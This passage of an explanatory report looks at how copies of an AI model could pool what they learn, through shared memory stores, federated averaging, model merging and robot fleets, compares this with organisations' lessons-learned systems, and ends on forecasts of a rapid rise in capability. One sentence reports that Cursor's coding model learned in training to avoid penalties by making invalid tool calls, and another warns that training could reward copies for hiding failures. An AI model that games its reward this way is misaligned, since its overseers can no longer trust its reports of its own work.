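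### Four causes of disagreement

| Why the lessons disagree | Example | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| One is false | An order failed on a Friday because the supplier had a power cut, and a copy noted that the supplier rejects Friday orders | Evidence, such as how often Friday orders succeed |
| One is out of date | The supplier has raised its limit from 500 lines per order to 1,000 | Dates, so that the newer note replaces the older one |
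| Both are right in different settings | The supplier's ordering system and its website need different date formats | A stated condition on each lesson |
| They reflect different people's wishes | The accounts department wants prices shown with tax and the sales team wants them without | Separate stores, so that each copy follows its own user |

A merging process does harm when it applies a remedy to the wrong kind of disagreement. Keeping only the newest note is right for the line limit, but it deletes a true lesson when the two notes apply to different settings. Counting votes is a good way to test the claim that the supplier rejects Friday orders, but it would impose the sales team's preference on the accountants whenever the sales team is larger. Adding a condition to a false lesson, such as "the supplier rejects Friday orders in winter", makes the mistake harder to find.

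ShareMem shares procedures but keeps preferences private, because evidence can't show that one of two conflicting preferences is wrong. Hu and colleagues also tested a store that ranked everyone's preferences by how well they matched the task. On average, fewer than two of the ten preferences it retrieved belonged to the current user, and scores were lower than when the software reserved seven of the ten places for that user.

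### How a merged note can lose its condition

Most lessons have the form "in this setting, do that". Two lessons conflict only if both settings can apply at once and a copy can't follow both instructions. A merging process finds similar lessons the same way it finds duplicates, then uses a language model or a set of rules to compare the settings, actions and results in each pair. If the settings overlap and the actions clash, the process has to choose how to resolve the conflict.

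This comparison goes wrong if an earlier step has shortened the notes, as in this invented case.

| Note | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw note, 7 December | The ordering program sent an order dated 07/12/2026 and the supplier's system rejected it. The system accepted the same order dated 2026-12-07. |
| Raw note, 9 December | I uploaded a stock order to the supplier's website as a spreadsheet. The website rejected the date 2026-12-09 and accepted 09/12/2026. |
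| Incorrect merged note | The supplier requires day/month/year. This replaces the advice of 7 December. |
| Correct merged note | Orders from the ordering program need year-month-day (one accepted, 7 December). Spreadsheets uploaded to the website need day/month/year (one accepted, 9 December). |

Two reasonable-looking steps produce the incorrect note. The process first shortens the raw notes to "the supplier requires year-month-day" and "the supplier requires day/month/year". The shortened notes contradict each other, so it then keeps the newer one. The next copy to work on the ordering program changes the date format, and the supplier rejects every order.

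A process that rereads the raw notes can detect that the two orders went through different channels. A copy could confirm this by sending one more order from the ordering program in the old format. If the supplier accepts it, the older lesson still holds for orders sent from that program. But if the first copy had recorded only its conclusion, the store would have no record of which channel it used. Copies should therefore write down the circumstances of a lesson even when they seem irrelevant, and the store should keep raw notes after merging them.

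MemCo, Liao and colleagues' shared memory for agents in household simulations, is designed to keep conditions attached to lessons. Before an agent shares a lesson, the software replaces particular objects with general roles but keeps the conditions, the sequence of actions and the outcome. It treats lessons from two agents as the same only if all of these match exactly. Each attempt at a task counts as at most one vote for or against a lesson, so repeating an action twenty times in one attempt doesn't count as twenty confirmations. When an agent later looks for help, the software discards lessons whose conditions contradict the agent's current situation.

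Exact matching prevents the mistake in the table, but it would work less well for a company's notes than for a simulation. If two copies described the same condition in different words, exact matching would count their evidence separately, and a good lesson might never get enough votes.

### Averaging the weights of separate copies

Weights contain no sentences to compare, so copies that have trained on different data need another way to combine what they have learned. The simplest is to average their weights, as Google does when it trains its Gboard keyboard models. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced this method, called federated averaging. In each round, the phones start from the same weights and train separately, and a server combines the results:

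$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the set of weights from phone $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on that phone, and $n$ is the total across all $K$ phones. A phone with 300 of 1,000 examples therefore contributes 30% of the average.

Averaging depends on the copies having started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network a different set of 600 images. The average of the two networks was a bad model if they had started from different random weights, but if they had started from the same random weights, it made smaller errors on the full set of images than either network did. Networks that start from different weights can use different units for the same job, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Copies of one released checkpoint avoid this problem because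 they all start from the same weights.

Even when copies start from the same weights, averaging their weights can miss the best compromise. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and two copies train on equal amounts of data. The loss, which measures how badly the model does, is $9(w-1)^2$ on the first copy's work and $(w+1)^2$ on the second's. The first copy does best at $w = 1$ and the second at $w = -1$, but moving $w$ the same distance from its best value adds nine times as much loss on the first copy's work.

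If both copies train until they reach their own best values, the average is $w = 0$ and the total loss is $9 + 1 = 10$. The best shared value is the point where the slope of the total loss is zero:

$$18(w-1) + 2(w+1) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 0.8$$

The total loss there is $9(0.2)^2 + (1.8)^2 = 3.6$. Averaging misses this value of $w$ because the final weights show where each copy ended up, but not how much its loss rises when $w$ moves away from that point.

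Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this problem client drift, where a client is a phone or other participant in federated learning. Each client moves towards the set of weights that is best for its own data, so the average moves towards the middle of those sets instead of the best shared set. *SCAFFOLD* proves that this drift slows learning even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data.

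### Why frequent synchronisation helps

An average taken early in training keeps information that a later average loses. If both copies start at $w = 0$, the slope of the loss is $-18$ for the first copy and $2$ for the second. The first copy therefore moves nine times as far on its first step, and an average taken then reflects how much faster its loss rises with error. After many steps, each copy has reached its own best value, and the difference in speed no longer affects the average.

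The next table shows where $w$ settles if the copies repeatedly train, average their weights and continue from the average. Each training step moves $w$ by 0.02 times the slope.

| Steps between averages | Value of $w$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.9 |

Averaging after every step finds the best shared value, but the copies must exchange all their weights each time, which is slow for a model with billions of them. SCAFFOLD lets the copies average less often by correcting each copy's steps. Each copy estimates how the slope of its own loss differs from the average slope and subtracts the difference. At $w = 0.8$ the two slopes are $-3.6$ and $3.6$. If the first copy always adds 3.6 to its slope and the second always subtracts 3.6, both settle at 0.8 however long they train alone. In practice these numbers aren't available in advance, so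 the copies estimate them during training. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) explains that with the ideal correction, all copies converge to the same best point.

But 0.8 is still a compromise, because no single value of $w$ brings both losses to zero, just as no single date format works for both the supplier's ordering system and its website. A model that can tell the two settings apart doesn't have to compromise. Suppose it also receives an input $s$, which is $1$ in the first copy's work and $-1$ in the second's, and uses $v \times s$ in place of $w$. With $v = 1$, $v \times s$ is $1$ in the first setting and $-1$ in the second, so the total loss is zero.

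The input $s$ serves the same purpose as the condition in the correct merged note. In a language model, the context can supply $s$, for example by showing that an order is going out as a spreadsheet. Training on both kinds of session can then teach the model both rules. If the sessions don't show which setting they came from, training can at best produce a compromise between the two rules.

### Merging language models that trained separately

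Federated averaging combines copies repeatedly during training. Developers also combine models just once, after each has finished its own fine-tuning, in a process called model merging. Merging would be useful to a company that has a dozen customised versions of one model and doesn't want to train another.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues set out a basic method, task arithmetic, in 2023. For each fine-tuned model, it subtracts the original weights $W_0$ from the new weights $W_i$, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. It then adds a combination of these changes to the original model:

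$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(W_i - W_0)$$

The number $\alpha_i$ sets how much of model $i$ to include, and $\lambda$ scales the whole change. A negative $\alpha_i$ subtracts a model's changes, which can remove an unwanted behaviour. If every $\alpha_i$ is $1/n$ and $\lambda$ is 1, the result is the plain average of the fine-tuned models.

The changes can interfere with each other. If one model raised a weight by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, averaging leaves the weight where it started, and both models lose whatever their change did for them. TIES, another method from 2023, is meant to reduce this interference. It first discards each model's smallest changes, which are often noise. It then checks whether the remaining changes to each weight add up to an increase or a decrease, and ignores those that go the other way. If three models changed a weight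 by 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3, TIES would leave out the −0.3 before merging.

Researchers mostly tested these early methods on smaller models, often with clearly separate tasks. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested a mixed collection closer to what a company might have. It used four language models and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, with overlapping and sometimes conflicting purposes, and tested random combinations on 16 benchmarks. Of six basic methods, only task arithmetic gave reliable gains. With it, about half of the merges of two models beat the original model, and every merge of six or more did, but the average gain was only about one percentage point, even with all twelve. TIES gained less than 0.2 points, and a newer method called Iso-C lost more than five points when merging all twelve.

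Some merges do much more damage. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both built from Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the specialists scored 84.4 and 81.8, but their plain merge scored 22.0. On a test of writing short programs, the coding specialist scored 59.8 and the merge 13.4.

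Across 22 merges, seven fell far below the original model and fifteen stayed near it or improved on it, with none in between. Lee and colleagues looked for a warning sign that a developer could calculate before merging. They measured interference at each weight as the variance of the models' changes. If $\tau_k$ is the change that model $k$ made to a weight, and $K$ is the number of models,

$$I = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tau_k^2 - \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tau_k\right)^2$$

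Two changes of 0.3 in the same direction give an interference of zero, while changes of 0.3 and −0.3 give 0.09. The researchers used a score based on the average interference to predict the results of 14 merges before testing them, and they were right about 12. The score raised no false alarms but missed two of the seven destructive merges, so a developer would still have to test the merged model. The frequency of opposing changes, which TIES tries to correct, was a misleading guide to which merges would fail.

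The size of the changes also mattered, and changes grow as models train separately. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging the copies did no harm. They then continued training at a higher learning rate, and within another billion tokens both copies had improved at their own subjects. But the merged model now scored 20.3 points lower than the original model. As with client drift, the copies became harder to combine as they learned more separately.

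Lee and colleagues also propose a repair, PRISM, which averages the changes and removes those that are small compared with the disagreement between models. For the mathematics and coding pair, it kept changes to only about 0.1% of the weights it merged. This restored the average score on six benchmarks to 67.8, almost the same as the original model's 68.0. But the model merged with PRISM didn't gain everything the mathematics specialist had learned, scoring 30.2 on a harder set of maths problems compared with the specialist's 53.6.

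Copies of one model have some advantages in merging. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that merged models keep their skills most consistently when the originals are of similar size and learned related tasks. Copies of one model are the same size, and those at one company may do similar work. But when the developer can collect the sessions in one place, as Cursor does, it can train a single model on all of them instead of merging. Merging is more useful where the data has to stay with its owner.

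### Robots that learn from each other's work

Shared learning has also been tested outside text, on robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and two companies had up to 96 two-armed robots improve a shared policy, the model that turns camera images and the positions of a robot's joints into movements. In the longest of the five tasks, which took two to three minutes, a robot put a phone and its accessories into a box and closed the lid.

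People first trained the policy with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then worked alone, while operators reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure. The software saved all the robots' successful attempts in one collection. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the attempt ended and searched the collection for similar moments. The policy then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments. It never imitated a failed attempt, so whether an attempt succeeded determined which robot's behaviour the others should learn.

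With 96 robots, success at packing the phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this in 120 attempts on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the lessons carried over to other machines of the same kind. Across all five tasks, each with its own policy and a fleet of 16 to 96 robots, average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

Learning from only a few robots could make the policy worse. After training with eight robots, the policies for packing the phone and assembling a stool did worse than the ones they started from, possibly because there were too few successes to cover the ways the robots failed. Training on a single robot in an earlier stage, which relied on human corrections, also sometimes lowered success. The researchers suggest that the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Lessons that suited that robot may have been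 wrong for the others.

How often the robots received new weights also mattered. With 16 robots, success was 75.0% when the software sent new weights every 100 training steps, 86.7% at every 500 steps and 80.0% at every 1,500. The gap between 86.7% and 80.0% could be due to chance, since each test had only 120 attempts. The poor result for the shortest interval doesn't contradict the example of the two copies, because here a central system trained one policy on all the robots' attempts instead of averaging the weights of robots trained separately. Very frequent updates may have left too little experience with each version of the policy.

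All 96 robots worked at one site, so the experiment provides little evidence about conflicts between lessons learned in different places. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes OpenBot-Fleet, in which robots of the same design learn from driving in different homes. Another system, FLEET-MERGE, combines the weights of separately trained policies. It matches up their units first to account for their different starting weights.

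Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested conflicts between tasks more directly in *Learning while Deploying*. Their 16 robots shared one policy for eight tasks, including restocking shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. Each robot received a written instruction along with its camera images, so the policy could distinguish between tasks, like the model with the extra input $s$. After four hours, or about 60 hours of combined robot time, the average score was 0.95 out of 1. On the four longest tasks it was 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only on human demonstrations. People stepped in to correct the robots when necessary, and scores on the long tasks included credit for partial success.

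The robots' records also conflicted because the same movement could succeed on one attempt and fail on another. Storing only the average result could have hidden a rare but repeatable success. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the whole range of likely results, and the policy learned from the better results in that range.

### How new lessons erase old ones

Catastrophic forgetting can damage skills that the new lessons don't contradict, because many of the weights that training changes also support older skills. If the current data contains no examples of an old skill, nothing in training counters the damage. In the example with one weight, a copy that has settled at $w = 1$ and then trains only on the other copy's work moves to $-1$, and its loss on its original work rises from 0 to 36. Large models have far more room to store separate skills, but they forget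 too. The mathematics and coding specialists that Lee and colleagues merged averaged 61.5 and 64.8 on the six benchmarks, below the original model's 68.0. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned models that Hitit and colleagues tested beat the model they came from. A common defence is to keep training on old examples alongside the new ones. Wang and colleagues did this with their robots. While the robots were working, the researchers also froze the part of the policy that processes images and language, so new experience could change only the part that produces movements.

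## What do organisations' lessons-learned systems show?

Armies, companies and government agencies have kept databases of lessons, called lessons-learned systems, since the late 1980s so that a mistake at one site is not repeated at another. A store shared by many AI copies has much the same purpose. Most of the lessons-learned systems that researchers have examined did little to spread knowledge. Some of the reasons apply only to people, but others would also make lessons hard to pass on between AI copies.

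### The lessons-learned cycle

The standard cycle has five steps. Suppose a military planner evacuating civilians from a hot country finds that the usual medical supplies run out too soon. She reports the problem (collection). Specialists check her account and work out which other operations it applies to (verification). They put the lesson in a database (storage), and other planners look it up or receive it automatically (distribution). The cycle is complete only when someone planning another evacuation packs more supplies because of the lesson (reuse).

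In *Intelligent Lessons Learned Systems*, Weber, Aha and Becerra-Fernandez (2001) surveyed commercial, government and military systems and traced their failures to two design features: the systems stored lessons as free text, and they were separate from the work the lessons were meant to improve. A program can't easily match a free-text lesson about the tropics to a plan it applies to, so the planner has to stop work, open a separate program and search.

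In *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap* (2001), Aha, Weber and colleagues write that this arrangement assumes users will remember the database exists when they need it, believe a search is worthwhile, have the time and skill to find the right lesson, and interpret it correctly. The intended users the researchers spoke to, at organisations including NASA and the Navy, mostly didn't use these systems.

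*Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems* (Weber, Aha and colleagues, 2000) reports that most potential users of military lessons databases considered them useless. One of them held 908 lessons, each with 43 fields to fill in. Its search engine didn't recognise synonyms, so a planner who typed "airport" could miss a lesson about an airfield.

Aha and colleagues wanted the planning software to track each decision and show a lesson only when its conditions matched. One lesson was to increase the medical stock by a third in tropical climates. They generated 100 plans for simulated evacuations, with and without 11 lessons taken from a Navy database of 5,120. With the lessons, the average operation took about 33 hours instead of 40, and casualties among evacuees fell from 11.5% to 8.7%. This is weak evidence for their way of delivering lessons, because they compared it with having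 no lessons rather than with searching for them, and because they had used the available lessons to build the program that scored the plans.

Later research did little to fill the gap. Hou and El-Gayar (2024), in *Two decades of design research on lessons-learned systems*, looked for studies of how to design these systems and found only 11 from 2003 to 2023 that met their criteria, none more recent than 2018. Only one of the 11 designs stored procedures. The other ten stored facts and rules, which leave out much of what an experienced worker knows how to do.

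### NASA's database

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System is unusually well documented because auditors examined it twice, ten years apart. NASA started it on paper in 1992 and put it online two years later. By 2002 it held more than 900 lessons, and NASA required project managers to consult it before major milestones and to submit their own lessons.

In 2001 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers and received 115 usable replies. According to GAO's *NASA* (2002), 23% had submitted a lesson to the agency's lessons-learned system in the previous two years and 43% hadn't, while 27% hadn't known the system existed. 58% felt that NASA's processes didn't give them the right lesson at the right time. Managers learned mainly from project reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues.

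Many NASA managers had no time to write lessons, and some worried that admitting a mistake would harm their careers. The database was also hard to use. One official estimated that going through it would take about two weeks, and a manager complained about digging through irrelevant entries for a few "jewels". Nobody checked whether lessons already in the database were still current. NASA counted searches but didn't record whether anyone applied what they found.

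GAO also describes a lesson that NASA learned but didn't follow. After the failure of Mars Observer, launched in 1992, NASA concluded that a spacecraft should send back data during the critical moments of a flight. Yet it designed the $113 million Mars Polar Lander without the ability to transmit during its descent, and lost it in December 1999. Investigators concluded that the engines had probably shut down too early because of a false signal that the craft had landed, but they had no data from the descent to confirm it. Transmitting wouldn't have saved the lander, but engineers could have used the data to learn what to fix in the next one. A better search engine might not have changed the design, because the project was under heavy pressure to save money and time, and a team can know a lesson and still decide not to follow it.

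Ten years after GAO's report, little had improved. The NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 projects launched between 2005 and 2011 for its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Sixteen had used the system, but only six of them found it useful. One manager found nothing of use but added that "we were able to say that we had checked this box". Twelve managers had contributed lessons, and only ten knew of the rule requiring them to.

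NASA had meanwhile weakened the rule. In 2002 it expected managers to report on lessons at each major milestone, but from 2007 they could wait until the project closed. A project can run for years under several managers, and NASA usually breaks up the team soon after launch, so the people who remembered an early decision had often left before anyone had to write it down.

The number of lessons contributed varied widely between NASA centres. From 2005 to 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory added 10 to 15 lessons each year, while Johnson Space Center added six in total. Funding didn't explain such differences. From 2008 to 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while Glenn Research Center received about $470,000, some of it for agency-wide duties, and contributed five. Formal procedures didn't explain the differences either, since these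 two centres were the only ones that fully followed NASA's policy.

Some managers thought their projects were too unusual for anyone else's lessons to apply. One team used its lessons on the next satellite in the same series but saw no value in telling other projects. These views could be an excuse for skipping paperwork or a sound judgement about how widely the lessons apply. The audit doesn't show which, because nobody tested whether the lessons that managers ignored would have helped them.

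GAO contrasted NASA with the car maker Ford. Every Ford plant had to raise its productivity by 5% a year, which gave managers a reason to look for ideas. Experts had checked the accuracy of the practices in Ford's database, and the company rewarded employees when it adopted their lessons. People seem more likely to use a database that they need and trust. But GAO picked Ford for its reputation for sharing lessons, and didn't measure how much of its productivity came from them.

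### Army doctrine and aviation reports

The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned keeps a database too, but it can also reach soldiers who never search it. According to Aha and colleagues, it sends out teams of lesson analysts and doctrine experts who write lessons into doctrine, the Army's official guidance on how to conduct operations. A soldier who follows the new doctrine applies the lesson without having to find it or know where it came from. This suits lessons that hold nearly everywhere, but real exceptions to a rule are harder to include. Aha and colleagues add that some organisations lack close ties between the people who collect lessons and the people who write the rules.

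The Aviation Safety Reporting System has a different strength, which is that people are willing to report their own mistakes to it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States send in accounts of errors and near misses. The person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who caused it, but a pilot who tells the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), could lose her licence. The FAA therefore funds the system but leaves NASA to run it, and NASA removes names before passing reports on. The FAA also generally waives the fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

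Analysts use the reports to write bulletins about urgent hazards and a newsletter called *Callback*, which had a circulation of about 85,000 around 2000. As with Army doctrine, readers get the lessons without having to search for them. The reports are limited as evidence, because nobody can ask a reporter another question once NASA has removed the name. Reporting is also voluntary, so the number of reports can't show how common a hazard is. Still, protecting reporters addresses the fear of admitting mistakes, which NASA did not do for its own project managers. One of them told GAO that people are never rewarded for describing how they caused a problem.

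### How far knowledge travels

Surveys can show whether people use a database, but not whether using it improves their work. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Darr, Argote and Epple looked for improvement by measuring production costs. They collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, all in one chain but owned by ten different franchisees.

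Each pizza cost less to make as the stores gained experience. Experience at one store also benefited other stores with the same owner. The researchers found no such benefit between stores with different owners, even though they belonged to the same chain.

Ten owners in one region make a small sample, and the result doesn't explain why knowledge didn't pass between owners. They may have had no reason to help one another, or their managers may rarely have met. In *Franchising, ownership, and experience*, a study of pizza restaurant survival, Kalnins and Mayer (2004) propose that an owner's knowledge is mostly tacit (hard to put into words) and tied to local conditions. A chain writes its knowledge down, so they expected that knowledge to help distant restaurants as well.

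A study of heart surgeons comes closer to separating a failure to communicate from a lesson that doesn't apply elsewhere. Many surgeons operate at several hospitals, and they take everything they remember with them. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly as the surgeon performed more operations there, while operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Their earlier working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), found the same pattern using patient deaths to measure quality.

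The abstract, quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist (2009), offers preliminary evidence that surgeons benefit from familiarity with a particular hospital's assets, which could include its equipment and the people they work with there. Surgeons don't choose hospitals at random, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that nothing carried over. But poor communication can't easily explain the result, because the same person did the learning and the later work.

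### How quickly organisations forget

Knowledge in the pizza stores also faded quickly. Researchers who study this kind of loss often treat an organisation's knowledge as a stock that grows with production and shrinks by a fixed share each month:

$$K_{t+1} = (1-d)\,K_t + q_t$$

$K_t$ is the stock in month $t$, $q_t$ is that month's output and $d$ is the share of the stock lost each month. If production stops for a year, $(1-d)^{12}$ of the stock is left.

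Estimates of $d$ vary widely, even for the same organisations. In the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut recounts two estimates for the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship of the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple put the loss of knowledge at 15% to 25% a month. Peter Thompson later allowed for other influences on productivity and arrived at 3% to 6%. A yard that stopped work for a year would have kept 3% to 14% of its knowledge by the 1990 estimate and 48% to 69% by Thompson's.

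Argote and her colleagues found no evidence that staff turnover explained the loss in the shipyards. Other research suggests that it matters who stays. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of two aircraft makers whose workers went on strike. Costs rose slightly around the time of each strike and soon returned to normal, perhaps because managers had taken the strikers' places on the production line and kept their knowledge of the work. Strikes differ from turnover, though, because most of the workers come back.

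Forgetting can also reduce the gains from deliberate efforts to improve. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* found this effect in a study of 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of one car maker.

### Which obstacles would AI copies share?

Copies of an AI model differ from NASA's managers in ways that remove some of these obstacles, but the obstacles that depend on the lesson and the work remain.

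| Obstacle | In organisations | For copies of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to write or read | Going through NASA's database took about two weeks | Much smaller, since software can record every session and a copy can read hundreds of entries in minutes |
| Fear of blame | NASA managers kept quiet about mistakes | A copy has no career to protect, but its training could reward hiding a failure |
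| People leave | NASA broke up project teams after launch | Every session ends, but the weights and any saved records remain |
| Judging relevance | Ten of the 16 managers who used NASA's database didn't find it useful | Remains |
| Missing context | Surgeons' experience at one hospital gave little measurable help at another | Remains, though a copy can read notes left by others at the same workplace |
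| Stale advice | NASA kept lessons indefinitely without reviewing them | Remains |

Fear of blame is the least certain of these. Cursor's coding model had no reputation to protect, yet it learned in training to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls. Similarly, if a developer lowers a copy's reward whenever it admits a mistake, the shared store could end up with few mistakes recorded in it. The FAA's practice of separating reporting from punishment may therefore be useful for AI systems too, although its record with pilots doesn't show that it would work in training.

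If AI copies recorded everything, they would avoid NASA's shortage of contributions, but their lessons would be harder to verify. NASA asked specialists at each centre to review a lesson before it went into the database, and most centres submitted only a few a year. The copies could produce thousands of candidate lessons in a day, far more than a committee could check. NASA managers already had trouble finding the useful entries among about 900, and AI agents have had similar trouble with overfull memory stores.

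The surgeons are the closest human parallel to copies working for different companies. A surgeon has the same training at both hospitals, and a copy that starts work at the wholesaler has the same general skill as a copy at a hospital. But the new copy doesn't yet know the wholesaler's software and suppliers. The surgeons' results therefore support the usual practice of keeping a shared store within one organisation.

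Organisations lose useful knowledge when their people stop practising, but copies of an AI model could have almost the opposite problem, keeping advice after it is outdated. A saved note keeps its exact wording for as long as it is stored, and fixed weights don't fade with disuse. A shipyard loses little by forgetting how to build a design nobody wants, but outdated advice can stay in a store for years. NASA's database had this fault, and reading the entries faster wouldn't have fixed it. Copies that check entries when they use them have some protection.

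## Why do some expect pooled learning to raise AI capability sharply?

People can pass on only what they can say, show or write down, but copies of an AI model can also share changes to their weights. Some researchers expect this to make AI far more capable than any organisation of people, once copies work across the economy and each gains from what the others learn.

### Where the argument comes from

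The idea is older than today's chatbots. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists copying and skill transfer among the things digital minds could do that people can't. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that regularly synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Developers already copy models routinely but are still working out how to share memories between the copies.

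In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton describes how thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights. Brains can't do this, because what a brain knows depends on its particular wiring. A younger brain has to learn by imitating an older one, which Hinton calls slow and painful. In talks, he has estimated that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information, while copies of a large model can exchange a trillion weights.

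In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site, Patel argues that once models can learn on the job, companies will use them throughout the economy. The copies could combine what they learn, so one model would in effect be learning every job. It might then quickly become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, even if nobody improved its algorithms. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" to distinguish it from one inside a laboratory, where AI systems write the software for ever smarter successors.

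Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He compared a superintelligence to a very able and eager fifteen-year-old who goes out to learn programming or medicine, rather than a finished product that already knows every job. When Patel suggested that copies in different jobs could merge what they learned, Sutskever said wide deployment might bring very rapid economic growth. He didn't think such a learner existed yet. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expected a new age of research to begin in 2026, after five years in which companies mostly scaled up what they already had.

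### How much can averaged weights carry?

If a model has a trillion weights stored in 16 bits each, a full exchange moves 16 trillion bits, equal to 160 billion of Hinton's sentences. But the amount learned can be a tiny fraction of that. An algorithm computes the weight changes from the session's data, the starting weights and perhaps some random numbers, so the changes can't hold more information about a supplier than the session did.

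A session of 20,000 tokens holds at most 340,000 bits, because 17 bits are enough to specify one of about 130,000 possible tokens. That is about one part in 47 million of the 16 trillion. Most of the session's tokens are predictable and teach the model little. If training uses only a verdict of success or failure, the verdict adds at most one bit. If the wholesaler's date format was one of four equally likely formats, specifying it takes two bits, and any copy can learn it by reading a single sentence.

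Hinton's comparison works better for skills that nobody can put into words, because averaging the weights passes on what a copy learned without anyone having to identify it. It also works for speed, since a thousand copies can study a thousand sets of data in the time one copy takes to study one. Developers already train large models much like this, with groups of chips that process different text and combine their weight changes at every step. Hinton credits this kind of sharing with letting a chatbot learn thousands of times more than any one person.

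In that case, though, the text already exists. Copies at work in different companies have to produce the experience first, and somebody has to judge which of it is worth learning. Patel's forecast therefore depends on four claims that Hinton's mechanism doesn't establish:

1. Copies can learn on the job about as well as people do.
2. A developer can combine their lessons in one model.
3. Lessons from one job carry over to others.
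4. Returns stay high as the fleet grows.

### Learning on the job

Patel's doubts about current models began with his own work. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick clips from his podcast, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things over many months, but a model lost whatever it had learned about his style when the session ended.

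Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was an ordinary image-classification problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a worker makes a hundred such judgements a day, so nobody could profitably build a separate training process for each.

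In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Patel gave up too early. He points out that a model can read notes hundreds of thousands of tokens long, use programs that earlier copies wrote for it, and retry from exactly the same starting point as often as its owner likes. Patel's line of saxophone students can do none of this. Companies also spend years training people, and Mowshowitz expects them to spend more on training a model for one job if general progress slows. This seems a good answer for work done in text and software, but it is less convincing for the biologist, whose skill is hard to write down in notes of any length.

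Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, thinks the gap between how people and models learn is one of degree. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust after very few examples. RL could work the same way, but models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Kongsilp's self-judging models collapsed, which supports the claim that models judge their own work poorly, at least for tiny models.

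Greenblatt also gives a reason why learning on the job might not lead to an explosion. He estimates that a human brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected training runs to use $10^{27}$ operations soon.

$$\frac{10^{27}}{3 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300$$

If a model learned as efficiently as a person from the same amount of computing, one training run would be worth about 3,300 human lifetimes of learning, and the model would be vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt concludes that models will either keep learning less from each example or need much more computing for each one. If each example needs that much computing, a large fleet could collect far more experience than it has the chips to learn from.

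Forecasts of when models will learn like people have varied widely. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. The same article quotes Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, saying that existing methods still rely on people to feed the model neatly packaged data. In August 2026, Patel still described the solution as yet to come.

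### Combining the lessons

Patel takes his idea of merging from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised copies are deployed and send what they learn back to a central model, or "hive mind", which trains on all of it in batches. Like Cursor's loop, this would train one model on everyone's sessions and avoid the risks of merging separately trained weights.

Permission may be a bigger obstacle than mathematics, since most businesses' sessions stay out of training by default. The cost of running customised weights could make this worse. Chips sit partly idle unless many sessions share the same weights, so *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that one person with private, constantly updated weights might use computing 100 times less efficiently, while a large company would have enough traffic to keep the chips running its own version busy. The organisations with the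 most valuable experience would then be the best able to keep it to themselves.

### From one job to another

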